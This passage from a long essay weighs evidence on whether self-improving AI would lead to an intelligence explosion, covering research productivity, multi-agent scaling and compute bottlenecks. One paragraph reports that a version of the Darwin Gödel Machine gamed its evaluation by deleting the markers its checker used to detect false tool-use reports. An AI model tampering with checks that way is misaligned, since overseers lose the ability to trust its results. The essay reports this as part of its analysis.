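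AlphaEvolve thus made its own underlying model slightly cheaper to train. This resembles a compiler speeding itself up, because the same training costs less but doesn't produce a more capable model. If a 1 percent saving led to only 1 percent more such discoveries, *k* would be about 0.01. If DeepMind spent the savings on a larger model, the extra 1 percent of training would make little difference. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems where a computer can score the answers. Lenat had similarly concluded that Eurisko did best where it could run its own experiments in fields that people had hardly explored.

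The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the same month, improves a different part of the system. It is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions, and it rewrites that code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, modifies some of them and tests the results on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The gain was smaller when the agent making the changes was not itself allowed to change, so part of the improvement came from reinvestment.

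One version of the system also gamed its scoring, as H59 had. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. This version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false reports.

The rise from 20 to 50 percent does not give a value of *k*, because solving software problems is a different skill from designing better agents. The language model and the procedure for choosing which versions to modify also stayed the same throughout. Better tools can get more out of a fixed model, but eventually the model limits what the agent can do. Training a better model would raise that limit, but each round would take much longer and cost much more than editing the agent's code.

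## Does human science show that research runs into diminishing returns?

Eurisko levelled off within a few years, but scientists have been reinvesting their results for centuries, using them to make new discoveries, build better instruments and train more scientists. Yet in many fields the number of researchers has grown far faster than the rate of progress. This is probably the strongest evidence against an intelligence explosion, since an AI that improves itself is also doing research.

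The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is therefore percentage growth per researcher. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so spending on equipment also counts as research effort.

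"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. Chip density has grown by roughly 35 percent a year for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity has fallen by the same factor, or about 7 percent a year. For crop yields it has fallen by about 5 percent a year. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

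Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish near the surface get caught first. He also cites medicine, where a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Stricter drug-testing rules explain part of that fall, but no such rules apply to transistor density.

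### How much harder is harder?

Falling research productivity is compatible with acceleration if each improvement adds researchers faster than the work gets harder. We can check this for chips using the same figures. At one doubling every two years, the slower of the usual rates, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Because both grew fairly steadily, we can estimate *r* by dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in effort, which gives about five.

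Chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, therefore have an *r* far above the threshold of one. For *r* to equal one, research effort would have had to double as often as the number of transistors on a chip, a two-million-fold increase. The estimate of research effort may well miss some work, such as advances in optics and chemistry that chip makers borrowed from other fields, but hardly that much. The high *r* didn't lead to an explosion because people designed the chips, and doubling the transistors doesn't double the number of engineers.

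The figures for the whole US economy imply an *r* of about one-third, well below the threshold. AI software could resemble either case. Research productivity fell in both, so its decline doesn't help us decide between them, although people often cite it as if it did.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft of the study, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, and according to the draft it would take 25 times as many researchers as a doubling did at the start. The number of transistors added per researcher had therefore risen more than a millionfold. The complaint about the word "harder" is fair, but doublings are still the right measure for an AI that runs on its own improvements.

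### Caplan's yawn and Naam's Intel

Bryan Caplan, who like Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, gave two "obvious reasons to yawn" at superintelligence in a post for Econlib (2013). First, clever people don't seem to get cleverer over time, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence. Second, self-reinforcing processes in the real world "eventually asymptote", or level off, so any gains should keep shrinking.

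Several readers answered the first point by noting that clever people have no good way to change how their brains work, while a machine could edit its own code. The second point, that progress eventually levels off, is true of every process anyone has observed, but a process can speed up for a long time first, so the important question is how high it gets. One reader noted that a brain running a hundred times as fast, or with a hundred times the working memory, would still have a limit.

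Caplan's fallback was "I'll believe it when I see it". Another reader asked if he would have said that about the first atomic bomb.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that corporations are superhuman intelligences that already work on improving themselves. His example was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and an enormous number of processors to design better processors. The new processors then run the software that helps design the next ones. This loop has sustained Moore's law, but the doublings have not sped up.

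Naam is right that a feedback loop isn't enough for an explosion. But Intel's research benefits from only part of each gain, because a faster chip speeds up the engineers' simulations but not the engineers themselves. An *r* of five would have produced sharp acceleration at a company where each doubling also doubled the engineering staff. Intel's history is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people are replaced, though it is good evidence about giving them better tools.

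In a second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, Naam assumed that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of effort. He calculated that if a team built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team, that AI could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

Naam got the 70 percent figure by dividing the square root of two, about 1.4, by two. But that assumes a team of intelligence 1 can only build a mind of intelligence 1, and in his example it has just built one of intelligence 2. An AI that does twice as much work in the same time should reach 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Its successor reaches 3.4, the next 3.7, and the series approaches 4. Progress still levels off under Naam's rule, but each machine is better than the last.

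Even the ceiling at 4 depends on each machine starting from nothing. If each one builds on its predecessors' work, effort accumulates and the series runs 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, with no ceiling. This is the case where *r* is one half. Researchers do normally build on earlier work, so Naam's difficulty rule gives steady improvement by a roughly constant amount per round. The improvement isn't explosive, but it adds up to much more than 70 percent.

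### Exponential effort, linear progress

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks science is the best available model of a self-improving AI. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) argues that scientific progress is linear even though the resources behind it grow exponentially. The number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet in his judgement physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. By 2012, computers were a million times as fast as in 1960, but the stock of useful algorithms was only a few times better.

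Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and took a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another with 100 units of effort each and chose the remaining discoveries that gave them the most impact. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially.

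His numbers don't fit that description very well. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did, so the third would have scored about 120. The total impact follows a square root much more closely:

| Researchers so far | Total impact in the simulation | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 801 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 1,133 |
| 3 | 1,357 | 1,387 |

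The difference matters in the second half of Chollet's argument, about an AI that rewrites its own code. He assumes that each of the AI's discoveries has a fixed fraction of the impact of the one before. If the fraction is one half, all the discoveries together can never have more than twice the impact of the first. The AI's speed is therefore limited while the impact of its discoveries keeps falling, so its progress falls toward zero "like that of a frustrated grad student".

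With the square-root rule, *r* is again one half, and the AI would improve by about the same amount every month until it had used up most of the available discoveries. Chollet accepts that the AI might progress exponentially at first if there were many big discoveries to find. He also allows that new ideas can open new fields, but he assumes that these ideas also come from a limited pool. His model contains no evidence about the size of that pool for AI, and the length of any explosion depends on that size. He warned readers to take the model as something from "a random blog".

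Chollet's longer 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that a self-improving system soon runs into bottlenecks in whatever it hasn't improved. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem solving, but thinks that improving one part of a system usually makes another part the bottleneck.

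Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had written that no complex system in the real world multiplies itself by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output is an obvious counterexample. He argued that people look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the economy didn't stop growing when some input ran short in 1200.

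That answers the general claim but not the one about science. Economic output can grow exponentially while the number of important discoveries per decade stays constant, if each discovery raises output by a similar percentage. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the measure, as it also does with chess ratings. Progress in physics has no unit, so Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries is an impression. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him that recent science has advanced at a constant pace, but disagreed about why.

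Yudkowsky objected more strongly to inferring the limits of minds from the limits of people. Chollet had argued that if brains were the deciding factor, people with very high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same, and that the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't. No person could have reinvented all of Go alone and then beaten the best players, as AlphaGo Zero did. This rules out a general rule that no single mind can outdo a civilization, but it doesn't show whether AI research is as easy to master alone as a board game, where a program can generate all its own experience.

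### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad makes a more careful case than the others. He argues that people who predict an explosion haven't given enough evidence, not that one is impossible. Their prediction, as he formulates it, requires AI's intelligence to keep growing exponentially or faster until it is hundreds or thousands of times that of an average person. He thinks such claims start out improbable and deserve little credence without very good reasons. Falling research productivity is one of his five grounds for doubt, which also include bottlenecks and physical limits.

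He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population, which was then growing faster than exponentially. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But growth slowed as families had fewer children, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

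Population growth is a good example of a feedback loop that stopped for reasons that couldn't be seen in its growth curve. But it also makes accelerating growth look less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests, since the acceleration had continued, with interruptions, for thousands of years. It spanned few doublings, though. Going from 200 million people to 3.2 billion takes only four, while a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take ten.

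Most published replies to Thorstad have appeared on forums and concentrate on diminishing returns. In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, progress must steadily slow, even if self-improving AIs do all the research. One reply pointed out that this is a mistake, because the AIs' research output may grow faster than the difficulty does, and noted that the paper itself avoids the error.

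Other critics have gone further and argued that standard economic models predict faster-than-exponential growth even with steeply diminishing returns. In these models, AIs can do most kinds of work, including building more computers to run AIs. This AI workforce would grow exponentially even with fixed technology. It also does research that speeds up the building of machines, so the growth rate itself increases. An *r* of one-third makes this slower but doesn't prevent it. The process would probably take years because it depends on building factories. That is much slower than Bostrom's idea of a takeoff within hours or days, but the change could still be very large.

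Thorstad's defenders reply that he never called diminishing returns decisive. He asked for a positive argument strong enough to outweigh all five doubts, and a model that produces explosive growth from generous assumptions doesn't provide one. This reply seems right but limited. Ord's analysis also gives Thorstad some support, because growth toward infinity requires rounds of improvement to eventually take almost no time.

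However, part of Thorstad's case depends on how much growth he requires. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and treats this as too slow to count. Someone planning for the future might worry just as much about that as about faster growth. The claim that AI will become vastly superhuman within weeks needs strong evidence, but much less is needed to support the claim that progress would speed up for a while once AIs do the research, and falling research productivity gives little reason to doubt this weaker claim.

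### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

Yudkowsky accepted in 2013 that adding scientists to a field helps surprisingly little, but he blamed this mainly on the people. He thought science had changed about as much from 1930 to 1970 as from 1970 to 2010, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, though he admitted that he knew most fields only from a great distance. He also thought an extra decade is worth much more than extra people.

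His example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part in the team at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the discussion. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into anything.

Yudkowsky infers that thousands of brains, with thousands of times as many connections between neurons, lost to one. The World Team played far better than its best member could have alone, so numbers helped. But most of its players knew too little to contribute, and nobody could copy a strong player's skill to the others. Players also had to explain every idea in words, so someone who had analysed a position deeply couldn't transfer that state of mind to a hundred people who would each explore a different variation.

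Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, which "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". Kasparov could use his opponents' ideas as well as his own, while they couldn't see his. Yudkowsky used the game again in the 2017 MIRI reply without this qualification. Given the qualification, the game shows only that one expert who can read a crowd's analysis can beat the crowd.

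His other explanations concern institutions. He cites Max Planck's remark that new truths are accepted only when their opponents die, in which case a field would have to wait for retirements however many people it employed. He suggests that an organization may have room for only one to five "heroes", and that other talented people stop trying once those places are taken. This would explain why a ten-person startup can seem as inventive as a company of ten thousand, though he admits the mechanism isn't very plausible. He also suggests that universities may be able to train people to publish papers but not to be scientists.

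He then lists ways individual scientists waste effort. They spend years at school learning what others already know. They sleep, fill in forms and use only part of their brains on the problem. A simple count of neurons puts humanity's computing power at about 10²⁶ operations a second. After these deductions, however, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much useful computing power as civilization applies to a problem like AI design.

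Yudkowsky doesn't quantify the deductions, and many of them don't bear on diminishing returns. If scientists in 1930 also slept for eight hours and filled in forms, sleep and forms can't explain why they achieved more per head than scientists do now. Such waste would make it easier for an AI to match human science, but wouldn't affect how steeply the returns fall. Only waste that gets worse as a field grows can explain the decline. Longer training is a good candidate, because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Chollet makes this point in his 2017 essay. Yudkowsky replied that the limit lies in human brains, because every newborn has to start from scratch instead of copying what others know.

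Research productivity has also fallen in very different settings, which counts against a purely institutional explanation. Chip companies plan their research years ahead and go bankrupt if they do it badly, while crop breeders work partly in public laboratories. Problems getting harder would better explain these declines than all of these institutions going wrong at a similar rate.

Still, the distinction between crowded researchers and harder problems matters for AI. In the economists' equation, crowding lowers λ and harder problems raise β, but we can estimate only their ratio, *r*, from a long record of steady growth. Suppose human researchers have a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, so that *r* is 0.8 and progress would slow. If AIs coordinated well enough to raise λ to 0.8, *r* would be 1.6 and progress would accelerate, even though the problems were as hard as before. We can't learn from the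 human record whether AIs would coordinate that well.

The history of human science also doesn't show what happens when researchers improve their own brains, because people have never been able to do that. This is Yudkowsky's strongest argument here. Better researchers could bring good returns even if adding more researchers brings diminishing ones. But this only removes the evidence against an explosion and provides none for it, because there is no record of what better minds would find.

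### Do teams of AI agents scale better?

AI agents, meaning language models that carry out long tasks with tools, already avoid some of the limits on human researchers. A developer can start a thousand copies of a trained model without having to educate each one. A copy can also begin with everything another agent has read so far, which Kasparov's opponents could not do. Combining what the copies then learn is harder, because they mostly share it through written messages and reports, much as people do.

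Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team in which a lead agent divides up a question and sends other agents to search for parts of the answer. The team scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test of research questions and used roughly four times as much text. Anthropic found that teams suited broad searches best, and that most programming tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on separately.

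Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, giving single agents and several kinds of team the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The teams used part of their budget to communicate, which left less for the problem.

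In an experiment by Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, running more AI agents in parallel helped mainly when they could work on different problems. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 copies of the model Claude wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines for about $20,000. At first there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, so each agent could fix a different failure. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as one huge task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work, so the team was hardly better than a single agent. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an existing compiler, compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random few. Each agent then ran into different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

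These results support Yudkowsky's claim that some of the limits on human teams come from human brains, because the agents needed no training and cost very little to add. But the agents had limits too. Identical copies tend to get stuck in the same place, so a team of them is less varied than a team of people. And when the steps of a task must happen in order, extra workers don't help, human or not. Yudkowsky had also considered this explanation for diminishing returns in science, and counted it among the more charitable ones.

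Carlini's solution suggests that how well a team scales depends partly on how cleverly someone divides the problem. In his project a person did that, with the help of a finished compiler that already produced correct results. AI researchers have no such reference for a model better than any that exists. Later models may learn to divide up their own work, which would raise λ even if ideas stayed just as hard to find. Estimating that effect would require measuring how much sooner a thousand agents reach a given research result than a hundred do, which none of these three studies did.

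## Can faster thinking make up for slow experiments and scarce hardware?

Adding agents to a team can't shorten a task whose steps must happen in order, but making each agent think faster can. Yudkowsky calls the length of such a chain of steps its "serial causal depth", or serial depth for short, and regards it as the main thing that time provides. Engineers could not have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel could have hired many more researchers in 2013 but didn't, which he takes as a sign that its best future discoveries had to build on ones it hadn't made yet. (Carl Shulman pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for other people's discoveries.)

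Brains have little serial depth. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most a hundred or so consecutive steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ consecutive steps in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would have only about a hundredth as many steps. But a multiplication is far simpler than a remark, as Yudkowsky admits, so we can't infer from this comparison how fast an AI would think.

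He ranked the speed of minds above their number partly because ten ordinary minds can't follow one chain of reasoning ten times as far as one mind can. But he did not expect faster chips to drive an intelligence explosion, because processors had gained little serial speed since 2004. The first AIs would probably waste many steps on each thought, so better algorithms could speed them up on the same chips.

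### Waiting for the telescope

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Suppose a project takes nine months of thought and one month of experiments. If thought becomes a thousand times as fast, the project takes just over a month. If the project instead needs one month of thought and nine of experiments, the same speed-up still leaves it taking just over nine months.

Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one extreme, since almost nothing limits it except how fast mathematicians think. Particle physics and astronomy are at the other, because they depend on expensive accelerators and space telescopes. He suggests that if all astronomers thought twice as fast, they might make little extra progress because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

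He thinks most research is closer to mathematics in this respect. Observatories schedule every minute on their instruments, but most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which would make little sense if equipment were the scarce resource. This is decent evidence, though a closed laboratory may still have cultures growing in it, and they would take just as long to grow if the researchers never slept.

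Yudkowsky's other argument is that investment goes to whatever is limiting progress. Human researchers can't be made to think faster, so there has been little reason to build instruments that outpace them. If AIs thought much faster than people, faster instruments would become the most profitable thing to build. But he accepts that building them would still take longer than rewriting an algorithm. He compares this lag to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, which kept the reaction slow.

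So he expects a fast AI to spend some time waiting, but perhaps not long for people outside. He pictures a high-speed civilization "trapped in a box with slow Internet access", which would use every message to get faster tools. That requires a short route from thinking to better tools, and his main example is protein folding.

### What followed AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if the shape could be predicted from the amino acid sequence by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (building with atomic precision) was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". The AI in his story of an intelligence explosion gets its molecular factories this way.

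In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind contest about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Within two years, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Yudkowsky had been right to expect large gains from better algorithms. He had noticed that on some folding problems the best guesses came from players of Foldit, an online game, and concluded that the programs of the time were leaving a lot undone. But AlphaFold didn't work from thought alone. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. (He had also said that an AI could get a great deal out of data people had already gathered.)

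Nanotechnology has not followed from AlphaFold 2. Nearly six years later, Chan and colleagues still list "highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing" among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward.

One defence is that predicting a given protein's shape is different from designing a protein to do a given job. But David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature in 2003, long before anyone could reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins. Design has improved greatly since then. In 2023, the same group published RFdiffusion, an AI system that generates new proteins. About a fifth of the binding proteins they designed with it and tested stuck to their intended targets. That rate was high by earlier standards, but the researchers still had to make the proteins to find out which ones worked. Sticking to a target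 is also much simpler than assembling other molecules in a fixed order, as a molecular factory would have to.

Yudkowsky's defenders can also say that AlphaFold is not a general intelligence. The AI in his story predicts protein structures because it is already extremely capable, and it goes on to plan everything else, while AlphaFold can't plan at all. This seems a fair defence of the story, which nobody has been able to test.

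It weakens his use of protein folding as a milestone more. He treated structure prediction as the hard step after which fast infrastructure was close, but a narrow program took that step without bringing the rest much closer. We now have less reason to think that solving any single problem by pure thought would let a clever AI build molecular factories. It may have to solve many such problems, some with rounds of experiment between them.

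### Eighty-eight hours of mathematics

Evidence from mathematics supports Yudkowsky's argument better. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, resolving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours, which is a little over two 40-hour work weeks for a mathematician. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Yudkowsky cites as possibly the deepest of all human achievements.

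The agents did all the reasoning that led to the proof within those 88 hours. They didn't have to wait for any instruments, and a computer can check a proof. This is what one would expect in a field where only thinking speed limits progress.

The result is less useful for comparing the benefits of faster agents and more agents, because OpenAI's agents were both fast and numerous. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a hundred years of work by one agent running day and night. OpenAI hasn't shown how far a hundred agents would have got in the same time, or whether 100,000 would have finished sooner. The 88 hours also exclude any earlier work the agents built on, which may include the method itself. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his work with Levent Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies this.

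The proof was also expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and said they had devoted enormous computing power to it. Mathematicians need little more than time to think, but an AI also needs computing power. The supply of chips therefore limits how much fast thinking a laboratory can do, even in mathematics, and in AI research it also limits the experiments.

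### Doubling the researchers but not the chips

AI researchers test new ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AIs take over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, far more thinking will be available for each experiment. How much that helps depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, for example by helping researchers choose them more carefully and so run fewer.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory increases its chips per researcher. If the elasticity is above one, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below one, they are complements, and the scarce one limits output.

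A standard formula for total research effort, with equal weight on computing power *C* and research labour *L*, is

effort = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. Start with one unit of each and double the researchers. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and effort rises to (½ + ½√2)², or 1.46. With an elasticity of ½, ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1 / (½ + ¼), or 1.33. Larger increases give very different results:

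| Researchers, with chips fixed | Effort if substitutes (elasticity 2) | Effort if complements (elasticity ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 2 |

With complements, adding researchers can at most double the effort. But the two cases give similar results after the first doubling of researchers, so a laboratory that has only doubled its staff would find it hard to tell which case applies.

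### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade, so they could measure how far the laboratories shifted toward it. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

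They then allowed for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments, by measuring how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its biggest training run. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

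The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, based on a single figure for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took about 90 percent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs only 10 percent. Part of this gap may come from different definitions. A constant error in the ratio would do no harm, but if the true ratio changed over the years, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong. The two also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive".

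### How low is the ceiling?

Some sceptics have borrowed an elasticity from elsewhere. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which in the formula above would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed, no matter how many AIs did the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that factories are a poor guide. The economists behind such estimates typically saw the ratio of labour to capital change about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also counted workers without asking how clever they were. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if all of its researchers were as good as its best one instead of merely average. (Eight guesses are not much to go on, but the factory data don't cover the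 point at all.)

Forethought also finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible, because a laboratory with unlimited superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of its code. The ceiling also depends on the starting point. For a laboratory with today's chips and a single slow researcher, the same formula implies that no staff of any size or ability could work more than six times as fast as that one person, yet existing laboratories surely do. This makes the figure of six hard to believe, though it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

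Forethought's most important argument is that chips matter only because they run experiments. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many, so the number of experiments isn't fixed. The objection, which underlies Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, is that better algorithms don't help if experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, because they also let the laboratory train a more capable model with its biggest run, and the experiments have to keep up. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips.

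That would be convincing if the improvement came mostly from researchers' ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt that it did. Some inventions save more computing power the more of it one uses. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design called the LSTM by a factor of 6.3 in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations, and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times as large, without any further invention. If much of the measured progress in algorithms came from scaling up a few such inventions, it would slow down when the number of chips stopped growing, however many AIs were looking for new ideas.

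A second article, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, supports the same conclusion. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions. Researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop them and show that they worked.

The evidence for this kind of bottleneck has weaknesses too. The experiments behind the transformer comparison stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so applying them to large models means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale, and notes that models had recently improved though training runs had not grown much. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AIs might get better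 at it.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite limited computing power, better software alone would within a year achieve as much as a hundred-thousandfold increase in training. Epoch AI's first article leans toward expecting a strong bottleneck and gives progress on that scale a chance of around 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Judging by the table above, doubling is probably too small a change for either method to show clearly whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. The difference would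 be hard to miss with a hundred times as many agents, which a laboratory could afford for a short project.

### The months between models

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for a model to train. A training run adjusts the model repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result, so the run has its own serial depth. Chan and colleagues say the longest runs now take three months or more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one.

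Standard growth models leave this out, because they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to test one set of changes before planning the next. He therefore adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once, which rises as people or AIs find better ways to divide up and coordinate the work. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, an explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, research speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these is likely.

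A laboratory can wait less by continuing to improve a model it has already trained, or by making training more efficient so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much either can help.

Yudkowsky's argument about investment also applies to hardware. If chips are holding AI research back, money should flow to chips, and it does, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that companies spend on more hardware. But chip factories take years to build. The AI in Yudkowsky's story gets around them by solving protein folding, which has since turned out to be the easier problem, and AI companies are still waiting for new factories. Meanwhile, they have to divide the chips they own between thinking and experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing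 power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

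## What became of the proposal to measure the returns?

Arguments like the one over chips and experiments are hard to settle, partly because each side can adjust its assumptions after seeing the evidence. To prevent this, the last part of the 2013 report proposes that people write down their views on the intelligence explosion as equations, say which observations count against which views, and compare the results with history.

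### Three steps

As a first step, Yudkowsky wanted to turn each person's view into its own set of growth curves, which give the output (say, cognitive ability) for any total investment (say, years of research or of natural selection). Anyone could then calculate what the view predicts without asking the person who holds it. That person would also have to put the historical evidence into matching units, say which curves the evidence rules out, and state any assumptions about how one curve limits another.

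His argument about the pace of hominid evolution nearly has this form, because it rules out a curve on which each equal increase in intelligence takes ten times as much evolution as the last. To complete the first step, he would still have to define equal increases and say how much the strength of selection changed.

The second step would put everyone's curves into a common format. Without yet taking sides, the compilers would mainly produce a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which observations people think count against each assumption.

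In the third step, researchers would start with a wide range of possible curves, give simpler and more regular ones a higher initial probability, and then adjust the probabilities in light of the historical record. Yudkowsky wanted them to forecast from every combination of curves still consistent with that record, rather than from the single best fit, because the evidence is usually too thin to identify one.

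This method also favours models whose precise predictions come true. Suppose one model predicts that chips double in speed every 18 to 24 months, and another gives equal probability to every doubling time from one month to ten years. If the doubling time turns out to be 20 months, the odds in favour of the first model rise about twentyfold.

### Questions worth asking

Even if all of this worked, Yudkowsky expected mostly yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions. He thought one answer would be that AI does "go FOOM", without showing how fast, and that early attempts would more probably result in "Dunno". He admitted that if a model's answer was no, he would probably expect to find a mistake in the model.

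He sorted the questions by how useful an answer would be and how likely research was to provide one.

| His view in 2013 | Questions |
|---|---|
| Useful, and new information seemed possible | Could an AI less intelligent than people start an explosion? How steeply would AI improve near human level? Would early growth be smooth or jerky? |
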